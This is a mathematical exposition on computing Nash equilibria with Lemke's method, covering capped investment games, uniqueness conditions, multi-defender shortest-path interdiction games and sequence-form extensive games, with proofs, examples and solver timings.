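Lemke's method fails on Game B with the vector of ones but works with a vector that contains zeros. To examine the cases in between, we can give each investment row weight 1 and each cap row weight δ ≥ 0, which relaxes the caps to u_i + δz0.

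A ray on which z0 stays constant is still impossible. The slacks force ξ = 0 as before. If a multiplier v_i grew along the ray, player i would be at its relaxed cap, which is positive, and v_i would have to be both zero and growing, which is a contradiction.

If z0 grows, we can scale the direction so that ζ = 1. The rates of change then have to satisfy

ξ ≥ 0, Gξ + μ + 1 ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0, δ − ξ ≥ 0,

with the usual complementarity in each pair. These are the equilibrium conditions of another capped game with the same G, in which every stand-alone investment is −1 and every cap is δ. A secondary ray needs a nonzero equilibrium ξ of this auxiliary game. In other words, players who would all rather not invest must be able to talk each other into investing within a cap of δ. In Game B with δ = 1, the profile (1,1) is such an equilibrium, since each target is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

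How small δ must be depends on how much encouragement the players receive. Let c be the largest total encouragement any player receives, which is the maximum over i of the sum of −G_ij over the neighbours j with G_ij < 0. Let m > 0 be the largest investment in ξ. The player who invests m invests no more than its target, which is at most −1 + cm, so m ≤ −1 + cm. If c ≤ 1, this is impossible. If c > 1, then m ≥ 1/(c − 1), which exceeds the cap when δ < 1/(c − 1).

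No secondary ray exists if c ≤ 1 or δ < 1/(c − 1). The bound is exact in Game B, where c = 2, because Lemke's method succeeds for every δ below 1 and fails at δ = 1. But the path gets long as δ approaches the bound. With δ = 0.9, player 1's investment rises to 26 and the tax to about 26.7 before the relaxed cap binds, even though the true caps are 2. Setting the weights to zero avoids these large intermediate values.

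The auxiliary game also shows that copositivity is a stronger condition than needed when the caps are positive. Its equilibrium ξ, with multiplier μ, solves LCP(1 + μ, G), whose constant vector is positive. If G is semimonotone, this problem has only the zero solution, so with positive caps Lemke's method works with every positive covering vector d. For a general d, the stand-alone investments of the auxiliary game are the negatives of the weights on the investment rows, and its caps are the weights on the cap rows. The result covers the leader and the eager follower, whose matrix is a P-matrix, and hence semimonotone, but isn't copositive.

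### Pivoting on the region itself

The zeros in d leave the caps out of the artificial perturbation, so the caps stay fixed as bounds on the players' investments. Pivotal methods for affine variational inequalities are designed to treat constraints this way. An affine variational inequality generalises the variational inequality for the capped game by replacing the box of allowed investments with any polyhedron C, G with M, and −b with q.

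*A Pivotal Method for Affine Variational Inequalities* describes a path-following algorithm for this problem and extends the class of copositive-plus matrices and Eaves's class L from LCPs to general polyhedra. *A Structure-Preserving Pivotal Method for Affine Variational Inequalities* (Kim, Huber and Ferris, 2016) presents PATHAVI, an algorithm with the same guarantee that doesn't first rewrite the problem in a reduced form. Assume for simplicity that C contains no complete line. If M belongs to the extended class L for the recession cone of C (the set of directions in which C is unbounded), then PATHAVI either solves the problem or shows that a system of linear conditions has no solution.

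A box is bounded, so its recession cone contains only the zero vector. Every matrix then meets the definition, which only restricts how M behaves on that cone. The linear system always has a solution, because it requires Mz + q to lie in the dual cone of {0}, which contains all vectors. By the theorem, PATHAVI therefore finds an equilibrium of every capped investment game, which is the result proved above by hand. The theorem also covers any other bounded polyhedron, such as the set of ways to divide a budget.

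The paths also agree. PATHAVI starts at a corner of C and adds a multiple t of a vector chosen from the directions that point out of C at that corner. At the corner x = 0 of the box, this is a tax on each investment. It doesn't change the caps, because they aren't rows of the system. Each piece of the path stays on one face of the box, with each player at zero, between its bounds or at its cap.

Kim and colleagues also extend the convergence theorem. They replace the non-negative vectors with a general polyhedral cone that has an interior and contains no line, and assume that M is copositive on it and that q'z ≥ 0 for every z in the cone that solves the problem with q = 0. Under these conditions, PATHAVI finds a solution. They give an example that meets the conditions even though M lies outside the extended class L. Its smallest version is M = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] and q = (0, 1). As in a capped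 game, the guarantee depends on the sign of q as well as on M.

Conditions of this sort matter most where nothing is capped. In simulations of touching objects, the contact forces have no upper limit, and the class-L guarantee fails even for a four-legged chair on flat ground. Kim and colleagues ran PATHAVI on 4,579 contact problems with friction. It solved all of them with one of three linear-algebra packages and failed on 4 and 17 with the other two. PATH, an established solver that turns general constraints into extra rows with multipliers, failed on 2,060 with its default settings and on 108 with its starting procedure switched off. These problems are defined on cones, so the results don't show whether PATHAVI has an advantage on capped games. If the only constraints were upper and lower bounds, both solvers would work with the same region, since PATH handles such bounds directly.

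### When the equilibrium is also unique

None of these guarantees determines which equilibrium the method reaches, and Game A has three. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that a game without caps has exactly one equilibrium for every b if and only if G is a P-matrix. If G is a P-matrix, every game with caps also has exactly one equilibrium. Otherwise, some choice of b and positive caps gives at least two.

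The proof uses the standard fact that G is a P-matrix exactly when every nonzero vector e has an index i with e_i (Ge)_i > 0. Suppose that x and x̂ are two different equilibria and let e = x − x̂. If player i invests more in x than in x̂, its investment is positive in x and below its cap in x̂, so its marginal payoff is at least zero at x and at most zero at x̂. Marginal payoffs are the entries of b − Gx, so the first minus the second is −(Ge)_i, which must be at least zero. Therefore e_i (Ge)_i ≤ 0. The same holds, with the roles of x and x̂ reversed, for a player who invests less in x. For all other players e_i = 0, so no index has a positive product and G can't be a P-matrix.

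In the other direction, suppose that some nonzero e has e_i (Ge)_i ≤ 0 for every i. Let x keep the positive entries of e and x̂ the absolute values of the negative entries, with zeros elsewhere in both. Give each player with e_i ≠ 0 a cap of |e_i|. Such a player is at its cap in one profile and at zero in the other, and because e_i (Ge)_i ≤ 0, some b_i makes both choices best responses. For a player with e_i = 0, a sufficiently low b_i makes zero the best response in both profiles, so x and x̂ are both equilibria.

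The matrix of Game B, for example, isn't a P-matrix, since its determinant is −3. The vector e = (1,1) has Ge = (−1,−1), so the construction gives caps of 1 and allows b = (−0.5,−0.5). The game then has equilibria at (0,0), (0.5,0.5) and (1,1).

Game B itself has a single equilibrium because both of its stand-alone investments are positive. Massai and colleagues credit Belhaj and co-authors with a uniqueness result for games of complements of this kind. With b > 0 and no positive off-diagonal entry in G, the best-response map f(x) = min(u, b + (I − G)x) is increasing and concave. Suppose there were two equilibria. Let x be the smallest and x' the largest, and let t < 1 be the largest number with tx' ≤ x. Then

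x = f(x) ≥ f(tx') ≥ t f(x') + (1 − t) f(0) > tx',

where every entry of f(0) = min(u,b) is positive. So x exceeds tx' in every entry and t could have been larger, which is a contradiction. This condition restricts b as well as G, unlike the P-matrix test, which has to allow for every b.

Several easier tests imply that G is a P-matrix. Naghizadeh and Liu derive them from their theorem and recover earlier results:

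- If influence is mutual, so that G is symmetric, G is a P-matrix exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of its off-diagonal part is above −1. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours had shown that this is enough for uniqueness. In their line of four players with links of weight δ, the smallest eigenvalue is about −1.618δ, which explains why the equilibrium stops being unique at δ ≈ 0.618.
- In a game of pure complements, G is a P-matrix exactly when the spectral-radius condition for existence without caps holds.
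- If the absolute influences on each player add up to less than 1, G is strictly diagonally dominant and hence a P-matrix.

When links are one-way or stronger in one direction, the eigenvalue test can be applied to the average of G and its transpose. Passing is then sufficient for a P-matrix but no longer necessary. The inventor and the imitator pass, while the leader and the eager follower fail even though their matrix is a P-matrix.

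With two players, the conditions for uniqueness and those for convergence compare as follows.

| Condition on G | With two players | In every nondegenerate game with positive caps |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly diagonally dominant | G_12 and G_21 both between −1 and 1 | one equilibrium |
| Positive definite | G_12 + G_21 between −2 and 2 | one equilibrium |
| P-matrix | G_12 G_21 < 1 | one equilibrium |
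| Copositive | G_12 + G_21 ≥ −2 | Lemke's method converges for every d > 0 |
| Semimonotone | not both negative with G_12 G_21 > 1 | Lemke's method converges for every d > 0 |
| None | any | Lemke's method converges with zeros on the cap rows |

Combining networks, like the strong free riding in Game A, can destroy uniqueness without removing the guarantee for Lemke's method. *United We Fall* gives an example with two layers, each of which has a single equilibrium for every b. The influences are G_12 = 4 and G_21 = 1/5 in one layer, and 0 and 1 in the other. When each layer counts for half, the influences are 2 and 0.6, whose product is 1.2, so G is no longer a P-matrix. With stand-alone investments of 1 and 0.5, the combined game has the equilibria (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). If each layer's matrix is copositive, meaning x'Gx ≥ 0 for every x ≥ 0, then any weighted average of them is too, so the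 guarantee for Lemke's method still holds in the combined game even when uniqueness fails.

That example has two equilibria, an even number, because it contains a tie. At (0, 0.5), player 1's target is exactly 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. If player 1's stand-alone investment is 0.95 instead of 1, there is a third equilibrium at (0.25, 0.35). If it is 1.05, the only equilibrium is (1.05, 0).

*United We Fall* also identifies three types of layer that preserve uniqueness when mixed: symmetric P-matrices, strictly diagonally dominant matrices, and B-matrices. In a B-matrix, each row has a positive sum and an average larger than any of its off-diagonal entries. For example, if every player in a large group discourages every other with weight 0.9, the matrix is far from diagonally dominant, but it is a B-matrix, so the equilibrium is unique.

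Uniqueness also affects how the equilibrium responds to small changes. In games without caps, *United We Fall* shows that if G is a P-matrix, small changes in G or b move the equilibrium only slightly. At the edge of this class, a small change can make the equilibrium jump. Take the matching players with caps of 3 and stand-alone investments of b_1 and −1. If b_1 is slightly below 1, the equilibrium is close to (1, 0), and if b_1 is slightly above 1, it is (3, 2). At b_1 = 1, every profile on the line between these two points is an equilibrium. Massai and colleagues study such jumps for general networks of complements whose spectral radius is at most 1. In their banking application, a small loss in the assets of a few banks can cause a jump to a large total loss.

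## Budgets spread over many links: the shortest-path interdiction game

In the games so far, each player chose a single investment. Sreekumaran and colleagues study players who each spread a budget over the links of a shared network, and prove that the convergence theorem also covers this game. They introduced the game in the 2015 preprint with the misprinted theorem. The journal version, *Equilibrium strategies for multiple interdictors on a common network* (Sreekumaran, Hota and colleagues, 2021), corrects the misprint and adds experiments on real road and rail networks.

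Each player is a defender with a budget to spend on slowing down an adversary who wants to cross the network quickly. The motivating case is oil smuggling by the Islamic State, which the United States, Russia, Turkey and others tried to disrupt without a common plan. Older interdiction models, such as those of drug trafficking or nuclear smuggling, usually have a single defender.

### The game

Adversary i travels from a node s_i to a node t_i by the shortest route. Defender i can add x_ia ≥ 0 to the length of link a, at a cost of c_ia per unit, and can spend at most U_i in total. Each addition delays every adversary who uses the link. If the link's initial length is ℓ_a, its final length is

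L_a = ℓ_a + Σ_j x_ja.

Defender i's payoff is the length of the shortest route from s_i to t_i. The defenders choose at the same time, and the adversaries then pick their routes through the lengthened network.

With the other defenders' investments fixed, the length of each route is linear in defender i's own investments. The payoff is the minimum of these lengths, so it is concave, and a theorem by Rosen then ensures that a Nash equilibrium exists. But the payoff has a kink, and therefore no derivative, wherever two routes tie for shortest. Defenders tend to end up at these kinks, because investing more to make one route longer than the others doesn't raise the payoff. The earlier method of setting the marginal payoff to zero therefore can't be applied directly.

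### Replacing the shortest route with potentials

The problem is difficult because the defender maximises a quantity that the adversary minimises. Linear-programming duality turns the adversary's problem into a maximisation as well. Sreekumaran and colleagues take this step from Israeli and Wood's *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (2002), which studied a single defender.

Give every node v a number π_v, called its potential, and require that no link raises the potential by more than its own length:

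π_v − π_u ≤ L_a for every link a from u to v.

Adding these inequalities along any route from s to t shows that π_t − π_s is at most the length of that route. The largest possible value of π_t − π_s is therefore the length of the shortest route, which is attained when π_v is the distance from s to v.

Defender i now solves a linear program. It chooses its investments and potentials together to maximise π_i,t − π_i,s, the difference between its potentials at t_i and s_i, subject to the link inequalities and its budget. Only differences between potentials matter, so requiring the potentials to be non-negative does not change the optimal value.

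The reformulation makes the game a generalised Nash problem, because the lengths L_a include the other defenders' investments, which now affect the choices open to defender i. Each defender has its own potentials and so its own version of the link constraints. Schiro, Pang and Shanbhag (2013), in *On the solution of affine generalized Nash equilibrium problems with shared constraints*, apply Lemke's method to games whose players share constraints. When players don't share constraints, stacking their optimality conditions usually gives a complementarity problem without helpful properties, but the interdiction game is an exception.

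### One LCP for all the defenders

Let λ_ia be the multiplier of defender i's inequality for link a, and let β_i be the multiplier of that defender's budget constraint. As in the capped game, a profile is an equilibrium exactly when all the defenders' KKT conditions hold at once. The table pairs each variable with its complementary row.

| Variable | Its row in q + Mz |
|---|---|
| x_ia | c_ia β_i − λ_ia |
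| π_iv | e_iv + (sum of λ_i on links into v) − (sum of λ_i on links out of v) |
| λ_ia, for a link a from u to v | ℓ_a + Σ_j x_ja + π_iu − π_iv |
| β_i | U_i − Σ_a c_ia x_ia |

Here e_iv is 1 if v is s_i, −1 if v is t_i and 0 otherwise. Every row is linear, so the rows of all the defenders together form an LCP. The vector q contains the lengths, the budgets and the numbers e_iv, and M contains the remaining coefficients. Only the third row involves other defenders.

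If we add up the π rows of defender i, every λ_ia appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the 1 and the −1 cancel. The rows are non-negative and sum to zero, so each of them is zero. The multipliers λ_i therefore describe one unit of traffic that leaves s_i and arrives at t_i, with none lost on the way. By complementarity in the third row, this traffic uses only links on which the potential rises by exactly the link's length, so it follows shortest routes.

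The first row then implies that λ_ia/c_ia, the traffic on a link per unit of cost, is at most β_i on every link, and that the defender invests only in links where it equals β_i. The multiplier β_i is how much longer the adversary's shortest route would become with one more unit of budget.

### A game on a small grid

Sreekumaran and colleagues give an example with two defenders and six nodes. The nodes form a grid, with 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and 4, 5 and 6 in the bottom row. Links run from left to right and from top to bottom. All links start with length zero, and each defender has a budget of 1. Lengthening a vertical link costs 1 per unit, and lengthening a horizontal link costs 3. Both adversaries start at node 1. Adversary 1 wants to reach node 5, and adversary 2 node 6.

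In one equilibrium, the defenders invest as follows:

| Link | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2 to 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Every route crosses exactly one vertical link, so all routes have length 2/3. The multipliers confirm that this is an equilibrium. Adversary 1 sends half a unit of traffic along each of its two routes, so no link carries more than 1/2. Vertical links cost 1 and horizontal links cost 3, so the ratio of traffic to cost is at most 1/2 on vertical links and 1/6 on horizontal ones. Hence β_1 = 1/2, and it is optimal for defender 1 to spend only on the first two vertical links. Adversary 2 sends a third of a unit along each of its three routes. The busiest horizontal links carry 2/3, which gives a ratio of 2/9, below the 1/3 on the vertical links. So β_2 = 1/3, and defender 2 also invests only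 in vertical links.

The game has a continuum of equilibria, all with the same route lengths. If defender 1 puts a into the link from 1 to 4 and 1 − a into the link from 2 to 5, defender 2 can bring both links back to 2/3 for any a between 1/3 and 2/3.

### Why M is copositive

To compute z'Mz, multiply each variable by its row without the constant, and add up. For defender i, the four kinds of row contribute

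- Σ_a c_ia β_i x_ia − Σ_a λ_ia x_ia from the investments,
- Σ_a λ_ia (π_iv − π_iu) from the potentials,
- Σ_a λ_ia (π_iu − π_iv) + Σ_a λ_ia Σ_j x_ja from the link multipliers, and
- −Σ_a c_ia β_i x_ia from the budget multiplier.

The budget terms cancel, and so do the potentials. The product of the defender's own multipliers and investments cancels too, leaving only the products with other defenders' investments:

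z'Mz = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} Σ_a λ_ia x_ja.

Every factor is non-negative when z ≥ 0, so M is copositive. The sum measures free riding and is positive when one defender lengthens a link that another defender's adversary uses. With a single defender, the sum is always zero, as it is for any linear program.

The argument requires that no defender's investment hurts another defender. If defender j's investment lengthened the link for adversary i by some other factor h_ij ≥ 0, the products would only get new non-negative weights. But if h_ij were negative, because closing a lane to one adversary cleared the road for another, then z'Mz would be negative for a vector z whose only positive entries are λ_ia and x_ja.

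With two or more defenders, M isn't positive semidefinite, because z'Mz includes products λ_ia x_ja, which are negative when exactly one factor is negative. M isn't copositive-plus either. If the only nonzero entry of z is λ_1a = 1, then z'Mz = 0, but (M + M')z has a 1 in the entry of x_2a. The older guarantee for copositive-plus matrices therefore doesn't apply, and proving convergence for this game requires the newer theorem.

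### Why q lies in the dual cone

Let w = (x,π,λ,β) be any solution of LCP(0,M). The constants are zero, so the budget row becomes −Σ_a c_ia x_ia ≥ 0. All costs are positive and no investment is negative, so every investment is zero.

The link rows then reduce to π_iu − π_iv ≥ 0, so a potential can't rise along any link, or along any route. Since there is a route from s_i to t_i, the potential at t_i is at most the potential at s_i. Therefore

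q'w = Σ_i [(π_i,s − π_i,t) + Σ_a ℓ_a λ_ia + U_i β_i]

is a sum of non-negative terms, and q lies in the dual cone of SOL(0,M). Both conditions of the convergence theorem hold, and Lemke's method finds an equilibrium of every such game, barring ties.

The argument uses every assumption of the model. If some link cost nothing to lengthen, a defender could lengthen it without limit, and the budget row would no longer force the investment in that link to zero. If no route led from s_i to t_i, the potential difference could grow without bound, and the defender's linear program would have no optimum. The last two terms require nonnegative lengths and budgets.

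The assumption on the lengths is stronger than necessary. In LCP(0,M), the π rows again sum to zero, so λ_i is traffic that only circulates in loops. The term Σ_a ℓ_a λ_ia is then non-negative if no loop has negative total length, which is the usual condition for shortest routes to exist.

The proof also needs an investment to lengthen a link in proportion to its size. If extra roadblocks on the same road had diminishing returns, the link rows would be nonlinear, and a natural approach would be to solve a sequence of LCPs. Diao, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *A sequential linear complementarity problem method for generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, linearise all the players' optimality conditions at the current point, solve the resulting LCP, move towards its solution and repeat. These LCPs are typically much easier to solve than the nonlinear games that penalty methods solve at each step.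 Their condition for an LCP to be solvable puts the same requirement on q as the theorem used here, but they state it for positive semidefinite M, so it wouldn't cover the interdiction matrix.

### Pivoting against best responses

An alternative to Lemke's method is to let the defenders take turns, each solving its own linear program with the others' investments fixed. This procedure may never converge, because even two defenders can cycle forever.

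Suppose that adversary 1 can cross either links p and w or links q and u. Adversary 2 can cross either u and p or w and q, in that order. All lengths start at zero. Defender 1 can lengthen p and q at a cost of 1 per unit, defender 2 can do the same for u and w, and everything else costs them more. With budgets of 1, defender 1 puts a into p and 1 − a into q, and defender 2 puts b into u and 1 − b into w. The shortest routes have lengths

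min(a + 1 − b, 1 − a + b) = 1 − |a − b| for adversary 1, and

min(a + b, 2 − a − b) = 1 − |a + b − 1| for adversary 2.

So defender 1 always sets a = b, and defender 2 always sets b = 1 − a. If a starts at 0.8, b becomes 0.2, a becomes 0.2, b becomes 0.8, and a returns to 0.8. The only equilibrium is a = b = 1/2, which the defenders never reach from any other starting point.

Sreekumaran and colleagues compared the two approaches on longer versions of the grid, with one more column for each extra defender. They also rewrote the LCP as a mixed-integer program, in which a yes-or-no variable for each complementary pair determines which member is zero. The numbers of LCP variables in the table follow from the size of the grid, which gives F(8F + 5) variables for F defenders.

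| Defenders | LCP variables | LCP by pivoting | Best responses | Rounds | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87 | 0.008 s | 0.088 s | 3 | 1.3 s |
| 5 | 225 | 0.029 s | 0.021 s | 3 | 5.8 s |
| 7 | 427 | 0.065 s | 0.23 s | 3 | 22.9 s |
| 10 | 850 | 0.18 s | 0.029 s | 5 | over 30 min |
| 25 | 5,125 | 4.8 s | 0.26 s | 13 | over 30 min |
| 40 | 13,000 | 30 s | 1.75 s | 41 | over 30 min |
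| 50 | 20,250 | 75 s | 0.80 s | 12 | over 30 min |

Going from 25 to 50 defenders increases the number of variables about fourfold and the time to solve the LCP about sixteenfold. Best responses are much faster on the large games because each turn involves only one defender's small linear program. The mixed-integer program is by far the slowest, but *NashOpt* (2025), a Python library, uses this kind of formulation to compute all the equilibria of games with quadratic payoffs and linear constraints, which a single run of Lemke's method can't do.

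The best-response times include only runs that converged. With 25 defenders, best response converged in 13 rounds when the defenders took turns in a random order, but had not converged after 1,000 rounds in the natural order. At the speed of the random-order run, 1,000 rounds would take about 20 seconds, four times as long as solving the LCP. A modified version that penalises each defender for moving far from its previous choice converged in the natural order after 394 rounds and 28 seconds. Sreekumaran and colleagues prove that this version finds an equilibrium when all the defenders protect the same pair of nodes, but in general it is a heuristic.

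On real networks with ten defenders, the picture is similar:

| Network | Nodes | Links | LCP | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls roads | 24 | 76 | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Soviet railways | 44 | 200 | 16 s | 2.3 s |
| Eastern Massachusetts highways | 74 | 258 | 7.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Chicago roads | 933 | 2,950 | 836 s | 12 s |

Best responses converged on all of these without the penalty. In Sioux Falls, the LCP was faster with both two and five defenders. Best responses are usually quick, so it seems sensible to try them first and use the LCP only when they cycle. Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium takes only one linear program per defender.

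Sreekumaran and colleagues solved the LCPs with PATH, so the LCP times don't measure Lemke's method as described here, even though the journal's tables label them "Lemke". Ferris and Munson (1998), in *Complementarity Problems in GAMS and the PATH Solver*, describe PATH as a generalisation of Newton's method. According to the NEOS Server, an online service that offers the solver, PATH replaces a nonlinear problem with a series of linear ones and solves each by following a path from the current point to the linear problem's solution. Li (2010), in a thesis on speeding up the solver, calls the pivoting scheme for these linear problems a key component.

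An LCP is already linear, so PATH has little to approximate. But its path need not start on the primary ray, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it as it stands. The experiments therefore show that a related pivoting code works well on these games. They don't test the guarantee or show how many pivots Lemke's method would need. The times are also old, and those for 5 to 50 defenders are identical in the 2015 preprint and the journal version, although the two describe different software.

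### The cost of not coordinating

The main purpose of these computations was to measure how much the defenders lose by acting separately. Sreekumaran and colleagues compare an equilibrium with the best joint plan, in which the defenders pool their budgets and maximise the sum of the route lengths. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the two sums for the worst equilibrium.

They argue that this ratio has no upper limit. Their proof uses the long grid with F defenders, where a horizontal link costs 1 + ε per unit, and a profile that gives every route the length F/(F + 1). But this profile is not an equilibrium when F is greater than 1 + ε. The last defender's adversary has F + 1 routes, and F of them begin with the first link of the top row. Lengthening that link costs 1 + ε per unit, whereas lengthening the F routes separately costs F per unit, so the last defender gains by moving money to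 that link. When F is at most 1 + ε, the proof's ratio, (F + 1)/(2 + ε), is at most 1, so the proof does not establish a loss.

The conclusion is still correct, and a simpler network proves it. All the adversaries cross one shared link, then each takes a private link to its own target. All lengths start at zero, each of the F defenders has a budget of 1, and lengthening costs 2 per unit on the shared link and 1 on the private links. Each defender spends its whole budget on its own private link, because this adds 1 to its route, while spending it on the shared link would add only 1/2. Every route then has length 1. If the defenders pooled their budgets, they would spend everything on the shared link, and every route would have length F/2, or 25 for 50 defenders. The ratio between the two outcomes is therefore F/2, which grows without limit as F increases.

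On random networks the losses were much smaller. Over sets of 25 networks, the average ratio ranged from 1.3 for three defenders on 5 nodes to 2.8 for seven defenders on 25 nodes, and the worst single case was 5.5. These figures are probably too low, because Sreekumaran and colleagues ran best responses with ten random orders of the defenders for each network and may have missed the worst equilibrium.

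### All-or-nothing interdiction

Some measures, such as blowing up a bridge, are all-or-nothing. In the second version of the game, a defender either acts on a link or leaves it alone, and the link's length rises by a fixed amount if at least one defender acts. The adversary's problem is unchanged, so potentials can still replace the shortest route. But each defender now solves an integer program, which has no marginal conditions to combine into an LCP.

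The earlier argument would still fail if partial investments were allowed. A second defender adds nothing on a link where another has already acted, so the link's length depends on the maximum of the investments instead of their sum. That argument relied on concavity to make the KKT conditions sufficient, and the maximum isn't concave.

This version may not have an equilibrium in pure strategies. In an example by Sreekumaran and colleagues, adversary 1 can take a direct link a of length 7 or the three links b, c and d, which start at length 0. Adversary 2 can take c and d, or a link f of length 1. (A further link, which neither defender can afford, plays no role.) Acting on a link adds 0.5 to a, 2 to b, 1.5 to c, and 6 to d or f. Defender 1 can afford a and c together or any one of a, b and c. Defender 2 can afford either d or f. They then chase each other:

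1. If defender 2 acts on d, defender 1 does best with a and c, which makes both of its adversary's routes 7.5 long.
2. Since c is now longer, defender 2 prefers f to d, and gets 1.5 instead of 1.
3. With d short again, defender 1 prefers b, which gives 2 instead of 1.5.
4. Since c is short again, acting on f gives defender 2 nothing, and it returns to d.

If all the defenders protect the same pair of nodes, a pure equilibrium exists, because they share one payoff and no defender can gain by deviating alone from a profile that maximises it. When lengths are whole numbers, best responses also reach an equilibrium in finitely many steps, because each change makes the common shortest route longer.

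Such an equilibrium can still be poor. On the small grid with all costs and extensions equal to 1, two defenders with budgets of 1 can delay both adversaries by acting on the two links that leave node 1. But a defender gains nothing by acting alone, because each adversary can avoid any single link. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both defenders to do nothing, which is the worst possible outcome.

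Iterating best responses is the practical method for this version, and each turn requires solving an integer program. The number of profiles is finite, so a run that never stops must eventually revisit one, which a program can detect. On the long grids with up to 50 defenders, the method took about a second or less. On the Chicago network, it took 70 seconds with two defenders and more than nine minutes with five, and it hadn't finished after half an hour with ten.

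## The same guarantee in other games

Lemke's method fails after one step on the most compact LCP for two-player games with finitely many strategies. The convergence theorem explains why and shows how to repair the failure. The same repair works for several other kinds of game. The payoffs usually make M copositive, and the strategy sets usually put q in the dual cone of SOL(0,M).

### Two-player games

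Let x and y be the mixed strategies of players 1 and 2, each a list of probabilities with one entry per strategy. In this section y is a strategy, not the vector q + Mz. The matrices A and B hold the costs of players 1 and 2, so their expected costs are x'Ay and x'By. Adding a constant to all costs doesn't change any best response, so we can assume that every cost is positive.

In the lecture slides *LCP*, Illés gives the compact form, with M = [[0, A], [B', 0]] and every entry of q equal to −1. This form drops the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, so one rescales x and y at the end. M is copositive, but the second condition fails, as it did in the game with one strategy each, because the LCP puts no upper limit on x. For any x ≥ 0, the vector w = (x,0) solves LCP(0,M), and q'w is minus the sum of the entries of x.

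The repair is to put the probability constraints back. Let g be the lowest expected cost that player 1 can achieve against y, and h the same for player 2 against x. Both can have either sign along the way, so we write g = g⁺ − g⁻ and h = h⁺ − h⁻ with nonnegative parts. With **1** for a vector of ones, the rows are:

| Variable | Its row in q + Mz |
|---|---|
| x | Ay − g**1** |
| y | B'x − h**1** |
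| g⁺ and g⁻ | **1**'x − 1 and 1 − **1**'x |
| h⁺ and h⁻ | **1**'y − 1 and 1 − **1**'y |

Under the first row and its complementarity condition, player 1 can use only strategies whose expected cost is g. The terms with g and h cancel in z'Mz, which leaves x'(A + B)y. This is nonnegative because the costs are positive, so M is copositive.

In LCP(0,M) the constants are zero, so the last two lines of the table give **1**'x = 0 and **1**'y = 0. Hence x = 0 and y = 0, and the first two rows become −g ≥ 0 and −h ≥ 0. Then q'w = −g − h ≥ 0, so the second condition also holds. The method now ends at x = y = 1 on the game with one strategy per player and a cost of 1, where it failed before.

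Both halves of each equality are necessary, even though g is positive at every equilibrium when costs are positive. If we drop g⁻ and h⁻ and keep only **1**'x ≥ 1 and **1**'y ≥ 1, the strategies are unbounded again. SOL(0,M) then contains vectors with x = 0, h = 0, a large y and a positive g ≤ min(Ay), for which q'w = −g is negative.

### Games played in several moves

Chess, poker and most negotiations consist of several moves and are usually described by a game tree. A player may be unable to tell some nodes apart, for example because it hasn't seen the opponent's cards. Such a group of nodes is called an information set. A strategy specifies a choice at every information set, so the number of strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

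*Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) avoids this growth by using the sequence form. A sequence is the list of a player's own choices on the way to some node, so there are never more sequences than nodes. Instead of a probability for each strategy, x now contains one for each sequence, which is the probability that the player makes all the choices in it. The empty sequence has probability 1. At each information set, the probabilities of the sequences that continue with one of its choices add up to the probability of the sequence leading there. The sequence form requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget their own earlier choices or what they knew when they made them.

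These are linear equations, Ex = e for player 1 and Fy = f for player 2, where e and f have first entry 1 and zeros elsewhere. The LCP has the same form as before, with E and F in place of the single rows of ones and vectors g and h in place of the two numbers. The matrices A and B now contain the costs at the ends of the tree, weighted by the probabilities of chance moves.

M is copositive if the costs are nonnegative, since z'Mz is again x'(A + B)y. For a solution w of LCP(0,M) we get Ex = 0. The empty sequence then has weight zero, so the sequences that extend it do too, and so on down the tree until x = 0. In the same way y = 0. What remains of the x rows is −E'g ≥ 0. Now take any valid x̄, which satisfies Ex̄ = e. Then

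−e'g = −x̄'E'g ≥ 0,

and the same holds for −f'h. Their sum is q'w, so q lies in the dual cone. Lemke's method therefore finds an equilibrium of every such game, given a rule for ties, which these games produce constantly.

### Starting from a chosen pair of strategies

Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, rule out secondary rays in another way. They build the covering vector from any chosen starting pair of strategies, so that z0 becomes a weight between 0 and 1. At each point of the path, each player plays its starting strategy with weight z0 and a best response with weight 1 − z0. This mixture stays in the bounded set of strategies, so the path can't go to infinity, whatever the signs of the costs. In an investment game, setting the covering vector's entries in the cap rows to zero has the same effect.

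In their example, player 1 chooses L or R and, after R, chooses S or T. Player 2 chooses between a and b at one information set and between c and d at another. Play reaches the first set after L and the second after RT. After RS, chance selects each set with probability 1/2. The table gives the payoffs to players 1 and 2, already multiplied by the chance probabilities.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
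| L | 11, 3 | 3, 0 | – | – |
| RS | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 12, 0 |
| RT | – | – | 6, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 1 starts with probabilities 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 on L, RS and RT. Player 2 starts with 1/3 on each of a and c, and 2/3 on each of b and d. The best responses are RS for player 1, and b and c for player 2. As the players put more weight on these, z0 falls to 9/16, where L becomes as good as RS. Player 1 then shifts towards L until a becomes as good as b. z0 has to rise to 60/77 to keep player 1 indifferent while player 2 moves to a, and at that point RS drops out. Player 2 then gives up b, z0 falls to 0, and the path ends at the equilibrium in which player 1 plays L and player 2 plays a and c.

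If the starting pair gives every choice a positive probability, the equilibrium is also normal-form perfect, so neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy (one for which some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better). Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, use an observation by Koller and Pfeffer to explain why this matters for programs that play poker. At an ordinary equilibrium, a player who can count on winning $1 against a perfect opponent may still play for that $1 after the opponent makes a mistake that offers $10,000.

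An equilibrium can prescribe senseless play at information sets it never reaches. One remedy is to require every sequence of k choices to have probability at least ε^k, where ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. This changes only the vector q in the linear complementarity problem. The entries of q become polynomials in ε, which Lemke's method compares in the ratio test. Letting ε go to zero at the end gives sensible play at every information set.

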